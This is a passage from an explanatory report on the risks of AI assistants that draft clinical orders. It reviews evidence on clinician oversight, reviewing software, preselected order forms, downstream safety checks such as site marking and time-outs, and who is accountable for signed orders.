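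This evidence is useful because the doctors were treating real patients and the comparison included test ordering, but it is weaker on whether they noticed errors. The researchers report no planted mistakes, and the chatbot may usually have suggested what the specialist would have chosen anyway. The tests suggested in the chatbot's reports agreed with the specialists' notes in 70.7% of cases and conflicted in no more than 5.7%. In most of the others, the specialist had left that part of the note blank. The notes could therefore have been very similar whether a specialist copied every suggestion or ignored them all.

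An average can also hide rare errors. If the chatbot suggested an unnecessary scan for one patient in 100, and the specialists always ordered it, about 14 of the 1,380 patients who used the chatbot would have had one. Comparing the overall pattern of test ordering would probably not detect these extra scans.

### Which wrong orders would a doctor sign?

These studies suggest that clinicians are better at spotting something unfamiliar than a wrong detail in something familiar, and that they easily overlook omissions. The table applies these findings to drafted orders, which is an inference because most of the evidence comes from other tasks.

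| Error in the draft | How it looks to the doctor | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A scan that nobody discussed | Unfamiliar | Clinicians removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions |
| The wrong side or reason | Familiar, with one detail changed | Clinicians caught 6 of 22 wrong abbreviation expansions |
| A missing referral | Nothing to see | Students missed 77.8% of unsafe prescriptions when they got no warning |
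| An unnecessary follow-up scan | Cautious | MRI recommendations by inexperienced radiologists rose from 9 to 21 out of 30 |

An assistant could misinterpret an abbreviation in a way that is hard to notice. Suppose a doctor orders chest imaging for a possible "PE," meaning pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), but the assistant enters the reason as "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung). The order still has the right patient and body part, and pleural effusion is a common reason for chest imaging. Radiology staff who relied on that reason might run the scan in a way that isn't designed to show a clot.

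An order for something the doctor mentioned but decided against, such as the thumb splint in the test consultation, falls between the first two rows. The order looks familiar because the doctor remembers mentioning the splint. To catch the error, the doctor must also remember deciding against it, which may be harder at the end of a busy clinic than during the visit.

Orders might be easier to check than discharge papers. A doctor may read three drafted orders more carefully than a page of text, and "left knee" is easier to see in its own field than in the middle of a paragraph. But a doctor who can sign all the orders at once has little reason to stop at each one. The studies of messages and discharge papers can't show which effect is stronger.

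Who reviews the order probably matters too. The doctor who saw the patient has already decided what to do and can compare the draft order with that decision, much as the clinicians in the skin study compared the AI's answer with their own. A colleague who signs the orders later wasn't at the visit, and may not notice even a scan the assistant made up.

Orders prepared by an agent could be the hardest to review, because the agent may search the record, reach a diagnosis and fill in the orders before any doctor has thought about the case. In the PhysicianBench adrenal case, the agent based its long plan on the wrong form of the disease. A doctor who read that plan first would have seen the AI's explanation before making their own diagnosis, a sequence that made people in the skin study more likely to defer to the AI.

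## What makes clinicians' review more effective?

Prefilled order forms strongly influence what clinicians order. When two hospitals preselected a blood test on their forms, orders for it nearly doubled. Leaving the riskiest details blank might therefore prevent some errors that a completed draft makes more likely. Three other remedies have raised scores in studies, but no published trial appears to have tested any of the four on incorrect AI-drafted orders for procedures.

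| Remedy | Best evidence | Did clinicians face wrong AI output? |
|---|---|---|
| Show how reliable the advice is | Randomized trial, 72 physicians, written cases | Yes, in half the cases |
| Let clinicians decide before they see the advice | Randomized trial, 70 physicians, written cases | Only by accident |
| Have software review the clinician's decision | Two large studies of real visits in Kenya | Occasionally |
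| Leave key fields for the clinician to fill in | Hospital studies of preselected test orders | No AI involved |

### Accuracy cues

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, tested whether a warning could protect physicians from flawed ChatGPT advice. The same researchers had earlier given such advice to physicians in Pakistan. In the new study, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a percentage rating and a traffic-light color for each recommendation.

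The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be anywhere from slight to large. They received both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The published result also averages all six cases, so some of the gain may have come from the cases with correct advice.

According to the trial's registry entry, the researchers planned to base the rating on confidence scores for the recommendation from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 was also the model that had supplied the advice. The average score would set the color: red if it was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above this but under 100%, and green if it was exactly 100%.

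Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%. These invented scores show what a physician would see next to a wrong recommendation:

| Raters | Scores | Average | Color |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three detect the error | 30, 40, 50 | 40 | Red |
| One detects it | 20, 95, 95 | 70 | Red |
| None detects it | 90, 95, 100 | 95 | Orange |
| None detects it, all fully confident | 100, 100, 100 | 100 | Green |

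In the last two rows, the raters share the error and the cue makes bad advice look better. Orange is also hard to interpret, because most correct advice would probably be orange too.

Language models share errors more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Two models choosing wrong options at random would agree a third of the time, but two related models from Meta agreed 97% of the time when both were wrong. Wrong answers tended to match more often between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so choosing more accurate raters doesn't remove the problem.

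*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors affect majority voting. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

The cue trial may have made the raters' job too easy, because the researchers inserted the errors and GPT-5.1 was checking mistakes it had not made. In a hospital, it would be checking its own mistakes and might repeat them. For example, if a doctor ordered a procedure without naming the side of the body, all three raters might make the same wrong guess.

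Cues that work in a small test can also fail in ordinary clinics. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes six prompts and other aids that researchers built into an EHR to improve prescribing for older adults with diabetes. In a pilot at two clinics, adherence to the guideline rose by about five percentage points, but a later randomized trial found no effect.

Clinicians' accuracy also depends on how a model explains its answer. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with help from a language model. Step-by-step reasoning improved their answers most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. The clinicians in the skin study did best with no explanation, so a hospital should test explanations on its own staff before adding them to an order screen.

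### Deciding before reading the advice

If seeing AI advice early sways clinicians, it might help to have them commit to an answer first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared showing physicians the AI's advice before or after they gave their own answer, using a version of GPT-4 instructed to work alongside a doctor. The 70 American physicians they recruited, almost all in internal medicine, completed 254 written cases in total.

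In one group, the physicians saw the AI's possible diagnoses and next steps before giving their own. In the other, they answered first, pasted their answers into the system, and then kept or revised them. In both groups, the system could also produce a table of where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed.

Physicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. This three-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference under about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts most like ordering a procedure, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

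Both groups did better than the 75% that physicians scored without AI. That baseline came from the first answers of the group that saw the AI second, so part of that group's improvement may have come from thinking about each case again.

GPT-4's advice was usually good (it scored 87% on its own), so physicians who leaned on it tended to gain. This is why the result seems to contradict the idea that doctors should decide first. The trial included no planted errors, so it can't show which sequence is safer when the advice is wrong. Even with mostly good advice, the physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 of 146 cases after they consulted the AI, and rose in 52.

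The physicians also influenced the AI, which made its second opinion a poorer check on theirs. Everett and colleagues checked in 58 cases whether the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 3% of cases when the AI went first and in 48% when it had already received the physician's answers, even though it had been instructed to disregard them.

The sequence matters most for agents, because doctors who use a drafting assistant have usually already made their decision. A hospital could ask the doctor to record a working diagnosis before opening the agent's plan, and withhold that diagnosis from the agent until the plan is finished. In the adrenal case, a doctor who had first written down the correct form of the disease would have had an immediate reason to question the agent's plan. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement.

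### Software that reviews the clinician

Software can also check an order for mistakes after the clinician has decided on it. If it misses a mistake, the clinician's order stands, as it would have without the software. A wrong warning does harm only if the clinician acts on it, but an error in an order drafted by software takes effect unless the clinician changes it.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built such a tool, AI Consult. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of Penda's patients. Whenever an officer finishes a section of the record, such as the tests or the diagnosis, GPT-4o reviews what the officer has entered so far. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell offers advice that the officer can ignore, and a red pop-up stays until the officer acknowledges it.

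Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to reverse. A doctor could face the same problem when reviewing a drafted order after the patient has gone home expecting a scan.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without access to the tool. Penda had randomly given access to half the clinicians in each clinic. Physicians then rated a sample of 5,666 records without knowing which group each visit belonged to.

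| Type of decision | Reduction in errors | 95% confidence interval | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations (laboratory tests and imaging) | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 28 |
| Treatment (including medicines, procedures and referrals) | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 14 |

The result for investigations is the more relevant to this subject but the weaker of the two, because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences among clinicians and clinics. The alert colors didn't identify the visits with testing errors either. Raters found such errors in 29% of visits where the last alert about tests was red, 33% where it was yellow and 31% where it was green. The treatment alerts did point to real problems, with corresponding figures of 68%, 54% and 34%.

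Clinicians left fewer red alerts unresolved after Penda made the tool faster, coached them and showed each one how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. Installing the tool had not been enough to change what they did. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software recorded its alerts without showing them. After the changes, the share fell to 20%, while the comparison group stayed at 40%.

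This pressure worked, but with a less accurate tool it could lead clinicians to order unnecessary tests just to clear the unresolved alerts that managers count.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians who rated the records often disagreed about what counted as an error. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better documentation. Patients reported no clear difference in how they felt eight days later.

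*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial, tested whether an AI decision support tool affected patients' health. Among the 9,347 patients analyzed, treatment failed in 2.2% of those whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was also compatible with no benefit. One of the researchers, Bilal Mateen, said a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

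Experts in the trial also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 72% of cases. With this tool, ignoring good advice seems to have been a bigger problem than accepting bad advice.

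Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert from the tool flagged his raised heart rate and recommended checking his heart. Njeri heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She told Michigan Public that she finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time and that the rest are seldom wrong.

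With AI Consult, the clinician still has to type the order, and avoiding that work is the main attraction of a drafting assistant. A hospital could use one model to draft orders and another to review what the doctor signs, but the two models might make the same errors.

### Detecting a problem and choosing the remedy

Although it covered prescriptions rather than procedures, a study of medication reviews in England shows why software that detects a problem shouldn't necessarily choose the response. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) ran the model gpt-oss-120b on the records of 277 patients, and an experienced clinician then judged its findings.

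The model flagged all 206 patients who had a medication problem and 12 of the 71 who had none. But its whole answer, including the problems it named and the action it proposed, was correct for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%).

| Cause of failure | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too much confidence in uncertain information | 51 | Stopping a specialist's drug without asking the specialist |
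| Guideline not adapted to the patient | 49 | Restarting every heart drug a frail 80-year-old had stopped |
| Misunderstanding of normal practice | 30 | Treating two tablet strengths that made up one dose as a duplicate |
| Factual error | 25 | Naming the wrong ingredient in a heart drug |
| Unsafe sequence of steps | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive before arranging another |

Only 14% of these failures were factual errors, so a better drug database would not prevent most of them. Several could occur in similar form when an assistant orders procedures. For example, it could mistake planned scans before and after treatment for duplicates and propose canceling one, or recommend routine cancer screening for a patient near the end of life.

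The records contained coded entries but not the written notes that might have explained some of the decisions the model misjudged. Most of the failures would have caused little or no harm. The clinician judged that 7.5% could have caused moderate harm and one could have caused severe harm.

The clinician saw the model's answer before judging each patient, which probably made the model look better. The clinician and the model agreed on whether a patient needed any action in 95.7% of cases. Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times per patient and estimated from the variation that agreement should have been no higher than 87.8%. They think the gap arose because the clinician was drawn towards whichever answer was on the screen.

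These results support warnings that describe the concern and leave the remedy to the clinician. For example, a clinician can check the warning "The X-ray on file is of the right knee, but today's note describes the left." Clicking a button that changes the order to the right knee would mean trusting the model to choose the remedy, which it did badly in this study.

### Preselected orders

A pended order from an AI assistant is like a form with a box already ticked. Hospitals have used preselected orders for years to encourage recommended tests, and the results show that preselection strongly affects what gets ordered.

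Mehta, Torgersen and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of a Default Order vs an Alert*, studied hepatitis C screening at two Philadelphia hospitals. At first, an alert prompted clinicians to order or decline the test. Then, at randomly assigned times, the hospitals replaced the alert with a test order already ticked on the standard admission form. Clinicians who didn't want the test had to untick it and give a reason. Orders rose from 42.4% of 4,405 eligible patients to 80.5% of 3,229, and the share of patients tested rose from 38.1% to 69.9%.

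The effect of preselecting an order can disappear quickly once the preselection is removed. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a review, describes a hospital that wanted more platelet counts after transfusions. Clinicians ordered the count for 7% of patients before the hospital preselected it, 59.4% while it was preselected and 7.5% after the hospital reversed the change. All nine default changes in the review altered ordering in the intended direction, although several of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

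*Association of an Active Choice Intervention in the Electronic Health Record* (Hsiang, Mehta and colleagues, 2019) describes orders drafted with the help of medical assistants, the closest match to AI-drafted orders. Software at three primary care practices told the assistants when a patient was due for cancer screening. If the assistant accepted, the software prepared an order for the doctor to review and sign. Compared with other practices, orders for breast screening rose by 22.2 percentage points and orders for bowel screening by 13.7. The number of patients who completed screening didn't change, probably because they still had to book and attend another appointment.

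The hospitals in these studies wanted more of the tests, and the clinicians mostly had good reason to agree. Clinicians would probably resist a preselected order more if it were plainly wrong. But an order for the wrong knee doesn't look that way, and a doctor in a hurry may treat it much like an order for a routine blood test.

### One knee scan, two forms

Suppose a patient's left knee keeps locking. The doctor examines it and says, "Let's get an MRI of that knee." The assistant finds an old X-ray of the right knee in the record and concludes that the doctor meant the right. The order could reach the doctor in either of these forms:

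| Field | Completed form | Form that asks for the side |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | MRI of the knee | MRI of the knee |
| Side | Right | Left or right, with neither selected |
| Reason | Pain and locking | Pain and locking |
| Source | Not shown | "Let's get an MRI of that knee" |
| To finish | Click "Sign" | Select a side, then click "Sign" |

The doctor can finish the completed form without thinking about which knee it was. The other form requires the doctor to remember the knee, and the quoted sentence shows that the recording doesn't establish which one.

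*The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, another review, calls this kind of design "active choice", meaning the form requires a decision but suggests no answer. Identity prompts offer some support for this design, since typing the patient's details prevented more wrong-patient orders than clicking to confirm them.

If the software misheard "left knee" as "right knee," a doctor might copy the wrong side from the quoted sentence. The form could avoid this by having the doctor enter the side before it shows the quotation. It could also hide the assistant's choice and warn the doctor only if the doctor's entry differs from it.

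Some invented figures show what this might achieve. Suppose that in 10,000 orders the assistant chooses the wrong side 200 times, and doctors who enter the side themselves get it wrong 50 times:

- **Completed form:** If doctors missed two-thirds of the assistant's errors, as physicians did with drafted messages, they would sign about 133 wrong-side orders.
- **Blank side:** Doctors would sign 50 wrong-side orders.
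- **Blank side with a hidden comparison:** The two answers would differ in 248 orders, and the software would ask the doctor to check each one. Both would be wrong in only one order, if their errors were independent.

The doctor's and the assistant's errors wouldn't be fully independent, because both can rely on the same mistaken referral letter. Doctors might also resolve some of the 248 conflicts wrongly. Still, the comparison uses the assistant's answer as a check without first suggesting it to the doctor.

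### The cost of checking

Every extra step uses up some of the time the assistant was meant to save. Suppose a doctor takes 40 seconds to enter an order by hand and 10 seconds to read and sign a drafted one, a saving of 30 seconds. Selecting a side and reading the source sentence might take another 8 seconds, which leaves a saving of 22. But searching the transcript for 30 seconds to verify each order would eliminate the saving.

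Corrections also take time. The best-known evidence concerns messages to patients, which are longer than orders and harder to edit. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians. The researchers concluded that editing an AI draft may take physicians longer than writing a reply themselves, but they have not yet measured editing time directly.

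Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, said colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guessed that a draft would bring a substantial benefit only if physicians had to edit less than 30% of it. That threshold may not apply to orders, because changing "right" to "left" takes one click, while noticing the error takes longer.

The Kenyan studies differ on how much time a reviewing tool adds to a visit. In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, a difference that would add more than an hour to a day with 20 patients. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Clinicians in that trial had no special incentives to act on the alerts, which may be why they spent less time on them.

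A hospital can limit the added time by requiring the extra steps only for orders where a mistake would matter most. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and orders 2.5 items for each, as in the MEDIQA-OE practice consultations, would sign 50 orders a day. Eight extra seconds on every order would add nearly seven minutes. If only ten of the orders involved a side of the body or an invasive procedure, limiting the extra steps to those ten would add 80 seconds.

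Hospitals can measure these review times from the EHR's logs, but a short time doesn't always mean the review was efficient. A doctor who signs five drafted orders in three seconds probably hasn't read them.

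## What can stop a wrong booking after the order is signed?

Staff check a signed order several more times before a procedure begins, but many of those checks only confirm that the procedure matches the order. To find out that the order itself is wrong, someone has to compare it with a source the error hasn't reached, such as the patient, the original image or the doctor who asked for the procedure.

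Health services in England must notify the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the national regulator, when a patient receives a significant accidental or unintended exposure to radiation. The CQC's *IR(ME)R annual report 2023/24* records 447 such notifications from diagnostic imaging. In 88 of them, someone had referred the wrong patient, and in another 27, staff exposed the wrong patient because of an identification error. Checking the patient's name against the referral could have prevented the 27, but it would usually have missed the 88, because the person who arrived was the person named in the referral. The CQC's *IR(ME)R annual report 2021 to 2022* gives similar figures for the two types of error, 75 and 24.

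These counts leave out the errors that staff stopped in time, so they can't show how often an identity check works.

### Eight checks

No order goes through all of these checks. A scan may not need a pre-operative assessment, and many patients have no insurer that must approve the order.

| Check | What staff compare | A false order that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler's call | The order with what the patient says | The wrong knee, if the scheduler asks only about dates |
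| Imaging-request review | The request with guidelines and earlier scans | A scan with an invented but convincing reason |
| Insurer authorization | The request and notes with coverage rules | A false diagnosis that is also in the notes |
| Pre-operative assessment | The planned operation with the patient's health and history | An operation based on a false entry in that history |
| Consent | The doctor's explanation with what the patient knows | An operation based on a false test result |
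| Two identifiers | The patient's details with the order | An order written for the wrong patient |
| Site marking | The planned site with the patient, records and images | A needless operation on the correct knee |
| Time-out | The team's understanding of patient, site and procedure | Any error that everyone on the team has read and believed |

The scheduler is often the first person to speak to the patient after the order is signed. If the scheduler says, "We have you down for a knee MRI on Tuesday," a patient with one bad knee will probably agree, whichever knee is on the order. If the scheduler asks, "Which knee is it?", the patient has to name the knee. A call also gives the patient an easy chance to object, unlike a letter such as the London patient's screening invitation.

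Some insurers, particularly in the United States, require advance approval for expensive scans or operations. Their reviewers compare the diagnosis and notes sent by the clinic with the insurer's rules, without meeting the patient. This can stop an order if the notes contain no symptoms that support it. But if an assistant has put the same invented symptom in the note and the order, the two documents will match, and the order may be approved because of that symptom.

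### Review of imaging requests

British law requires radiology departments to question the referrals they receive. Under the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, known as IR(ME)R, someone must justify each exposure beforehand, as the government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* explains. The Royal College of Radiologists' *IR(ME)R implications for clinical practice in diagnostic imaging* tells departments to treat a referral as a request, not an instruction.

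The person who refers a patient for a scan must supply enough information to identify the patient and to judge whether the scan is worthwhile. The College's list includes the symptoms, earlier imaging, and the part and side of the body. A practitioner, such as a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer, then weighs the likely benefit against the harm from the radiation. The practitioner considers whether the scan would change the patient's care and answer the doctor's question, what earlier images exist, and whether a test with less radiation would do.

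Checking the image archive for earlier scans is a good defense against duplicate orders. If an assistant overlooks last month's CT and drafts an order for another, the practitioner can still find the first scan in the archive, which doesn't depend on what the assistant read.

A false reason is harder to detect. Suppose an assistant turns "no chest pain" into "chest pain and shortness of breath," and the doctor signs a request for a CT to look for a clot in the lung. The practitioner may correctly decide that a patient with those symptoms needs the scan, even though the actual patient didn't report them.

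For many routine scans, the review is narrower. A practitioner can issue written authorization guidelines that list the patients, reasons and exclusions for a particular scan. A trained radiographer can then approve any request that fits and must pass the rest to a practitioner. The College says the guidelines can't ask the radiographer to consider other types of scan, because the practitioner settled that question when writing them. A false reason that matches the list would therefore be approved without anyone reassessing whether this patient needs the scan.

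The College also recommends keeping the original referral available until the scan is done, so staff can go back to it if a later entry looks wrong. But with an AI-drafted order, the original referral is the assistant's draft. To check that draft, staff would need to review the recording of the visit or call the doctor.

The CQC classifies each case by where the error began. Of the 447 notifications in 2023/24, 146 started with the referrer and only eight were errors in justification. If a referrer gave a false reason and the practitioner believed it, the case would count among the 146, so the low number of justification errors doesn't mean that the review stopped nearly everything else.

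The same report describes how staff who weren't registered health professionals had been requesting scans, which the regulations don't allow. The problem came to light when one of them asked for more training, and an audit then found a significant number of such referrals. The hospital had expected its referral software to block them, but the software let them through.

Some orders are correct when the doctor signs them but become wrong later. The CQC's *IR(ME)R annual report 2024/25* (2025) lists failure to cancel unneeded referrals as a persistent problem, along with referrals of the wrong patient. Employers must now have a written procedure for making, amending and canceling referrals, which an agent that places orders would also need to follow.

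The regulations cover X-rays, CT and nuclear medicine. MRI and ultrasound don't use ionizing radiation, so the rules don't require a department to justify an MRI of the wrong knee, though it may review the request anyway.

### From assessment to time-out

Before an operation, American hospitals follow the Universal Protocol, which consists of verification, site marking and a time-out. The Joint Commission's *Right Patient, Right Care* notes that accredited hospitals have had to follow it for two decades. The current requirements are in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which took effect in January 2026.

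At a pre-operative assessment, a nurse or doctor checks whether the patient is fit for the operation. If the assistant booked surgery on the wrong knee, examining the patient can reveal the mistake, but the problem list may contain the same error. Later, staff use a standard checklist to confirm that they have the medical history, the signed consent form, and labelled scans and test results. The scans are particularly useful because they show the body directly, but this check can fail if the same false order led staff to scan the wrong side.

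**Consent.** When a surgeon explains the operation and the reason for it, the patient has a chance to disagree with either. A missing consent form was one of the clues that stopped the mistakenly booked tracheostomy. But if the clinic copies the procedure from the booking onto the form, and the patient signs without a proper conversation, the form will match the booking even if the booking is wrong.

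Staff must identify the patient by at least **two identifiers**, such as a record number and a telephone number, but not a room number. This is a strong check against bringing the wrong person into the room, but it can't catch an order that an agent wrote in the wrong record.

**Site marking.** Hospitals must mark the site when the procedure could take place in more than one location and the wrong location would matter. The clinician accountable for the procedure normally makes the mark, with the patient's help if possible. Marking can catch a wrong booking if the surgeon checks two independent sources, for example by asking the patient to point to the painful knee and then looking at the scan. If the operating list wrongly gives the right knee and the surgeon marks it from the list alone, the rest of the team will take the mark as confirmation.

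In the **time-out**, immediately before the procedure, the surgeon, anesthesia staff, nurses and others taking part stop and agree on the patient's identity, the site and the procedure. These three items are the Joint Commission's minimum, which doesn't include the reason for the procedure. The patient may also be unconscious by this point and unable to object.

In the Scottish study of operating lists, teams caught 86 errors and recorded no wrong operations. This is some evidence that the last checks work, but it doesn't prove that they never fail. If they missed 3.4% of errors, they would still catch all 86 about one time in 20.

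### Three false orders

A booking for the wrong side is the easiest of the three main errors to catch, at least for a painful knee. The patient knows which knee hurts, and an earlier scan may show the damage. A patient with a small kidney tumor that a scan found by chance can't feel it and knows only what a doctor told them, so someone has to check the side on the original scan.

If an order is in the wrong patient's record, the identifiers will match, but the patient can still catch the error by asking, "Why do I need a knee operation? My knees are fine." The patient is less likely to notice if the two patients have similar problems, or if the patient is confused or was already expecting some kind of scan.

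The hardest wrong booking to stop is a needless procedure on the right patient and body part. Suppose an assistant invents a suspicious lump on the patient's left kidney, and the doctor signs an order for a biopsy. The identifiers match, the surgeon marks the left side, and everyone at the time-out correctly confirms that this patient is booked for a left kidney biopsy. The patient can't say whether the lump exists. Only someone who checks the original scan, or asks the radiologist who read it, is likely to discover that there is no lump.

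Patients have a better chance of catching an invented symptom, provided that somebody mentions it. They are more likely to correct the error when told "You're having this scan because of your chest pain" than when told only "You're here for your CT."

### When two checks share a false entry

Suppose a surgeon decides to operate on a patient's left knee, but the assistant writes "right" in the order and the surgeon signs it. Three people then check the side. The miss rates below are invented to show the arithmetic:

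- A nurse at the pre-operative assessment misses 20% of wrong-side orders.
- A doctor who prepares the consent form misses 20%.
- A surgeon who asks the patient before marking the knee misses 10%.

If the nurse reads the referral letter, the doctor looks at the MRI and the surgeon asks the patient, their mistakes may be roughly independent. If so, the chance that all three miss a wrong-side order is about 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.004, or 4 in 1,000.

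Suppose the assistant also wrote "right" in the visit note, and the nurse and doctor both check the order against that note. Whether they catch the error depends on whether anything else in the note looks wrong.

| Situation | Calculation | Errors that pass, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources | 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.10 | 4 |
| Shared false note with a clue, which the doctor misses whenever the nurse does | 0.20 × 1 × 0.10 | 20 |
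| Shared false note with no clue | 1 × 1 × 0.10 | 100 |

A clue might be a sentence elsewhere in the note about swelling in the left knee. Without such a clue, the nurse and the doctor can both check carefully and still miss the error, because the order matches the note. The patient goes through three checks in every row of the table, but in the last row only the surgeon's question can expose the error.

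In that case, adding a fourth person who read the same note would not reduce the errors that pass. Halving the surgeon's miss rate to 5% would cut them from 100 to 50. If the surgeon marked the knee from the operating list instead of asking, all 1,000 errors could pass.

The real miss rates will vary with the hospital and the procedure. How much the checks depend on each other probably varies too, since staff may check an order less carefully when they know several colleagues will also look at it.

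### Wrong procedures that reach patients

Some wrong procedures get through every check. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025) covers American reports for 2024, and NHS England's *Never Events framework consultation 2024* (2026) gives provisional English figures for April 2025 to March 2026.

| | United States | England |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 127 wrong surgeries, including wrong implants | 166 wrong-site surgeries, with wrong implants counted separately |
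| Wrong patient | 12% | 17 cases (10%) |
| Wrong procedure | 11% | 4 cases (2%), plus 8 outside the surgical plan |
| Wrong site or side | 68% | 136 cases (82%) |

England has about a sixth of the population of the United States but recorded more cases, most likely because many American cases go unreported. Reporting to the Joint Commission is voluntary, and the Commission warns against using its figures to judge how common the events are or whether they are increasing. The English total also leaves out some cases that the American one includes. From April 2021, NHS England's *Revised Never Events policy and framework* excludes removal of the wrong tooth, but wrong-tooth procedures made up 14% of the American wrong-site cases.

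Many of the procedures were small. Nerve blocks and other injections accounted for 68 of the 166 English cases, or 41%. In the American reports, nerve blocks and pain injections made up a third of the wrong-side cases. Doctors may give these injections in an ordinary clinic, like the steroid injection for "that knee," so hospitals can't limit careful site checks to the operating room.

The American reviewers identified 1,520 contributing factors in 127 wrong surgeries, about 12 for each. A missing or incomplete time-out accounted for 10% of these factors, or roughly 152. That is more than the number of cases, so reviewers must have recorded it more than once for some of them, and the figure can't be used to count the operations that went ahead without a proper time-out. But part of the problem was staff skipping the time-out or not completing it, which a better order would not fix.

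Neither count is a good way to find operations that result from false orders. NHS England's *Never Events list 2018* (2018) defines wrong-site surgery as an invasive procedure on the wrong patient or at the wrong site, but excludes cases due to incorrect referral letters or laboratory results. If an assistant wrote "right knee" instead of "left knee" in a referral letter and the surgeon therefore operated on the right knee, the case would apparently not count.

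A needless operation on the correct site doesn't fit the English definition. The American definition includes a "wrong (unintended) procedure," but a hospital might reasonably say the procedure was intended, because a doctor ordered it, the patient agreed to it and a surgeon planned it. The biopsy of the nonexistent kidney lump could therefore be missing from both counts even if someone later discovered the mistake.

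### Automating the later checks

Hospitals may also use software for some of these checks. A booking agent could do better than a busy scheduler by asking every patient "Which knee is it?" and comparing the answer with the order. But if the agent's only task is to find a free appointment, the hospital loses a conversation in which a patient might have said that something was wrong. The published results for the scheduling agents CareConnect and Polaris don't measure how often an agent notices that the order it is booking makes no sense.

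The Royal College of Radiologists wants administrative staff who handle referrals to confirm the patient's identity, look for duplicates and tell the referrer when information is missing. A hospital that automates the job would have to build each of these tasks into the software and decide what happens when a patient gives an unexpected answer. An agent that changes the order to match the patient's answer could introduce a new error, so it would be safer to refer the discrepancy to the doctor who saw the patient.

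Authorization guidelines consist of precise criteria that software could apply consistently, but it would be comparing one piece of text with another. A radiographer might remember the patient from last week or notice that the history doesn't fit the patient's age, even if the guideline mentions neither. In *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*, the CQC tells developers that AI may support human decisions under these regulations but can't legally replace them.

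Insurer authorization could lose almost all its value as a check. For example, one model might draft an order from a visit note, a second might write the request to the insurer from the same note, and the insurer's software might approve it because the stated symptoms meet the rules. A single false sentence in the note would then have produced an order, a supporting letter and an approval. A surgeon who sees all three may take them as independent opinions in favor of the operation.

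Current incident figures would be unlikely to reveal a wrong procedure that began with an AI-drafted order, because the American and English surgical counts don't separate these orders from others. In August 2026, the patient safety nonprofit ECRI (2026) expanded its Problem Reporting Network to collect and investigate AI errors in patient care, and called for more data on them. Its investigators can trace a wrong procedure back to an assistant only if the hospital has kept the draft, the source the assistant used and a record of what the clinician changed.

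## Who must approve an AI-drafted order, and who answers for a wrong one?

In American hospitals that take part in Medicare, a practitioner must sign every order, including those drafted by AI. The signature makes the practitioner answerable for the order but doesn't prove that they checked it. American device rules have a similar gap because they cover whether clinicians can review the software's suggestions, but not whether they do. Utah is testing whether AI can eventually renew some prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval.

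### Who may sign

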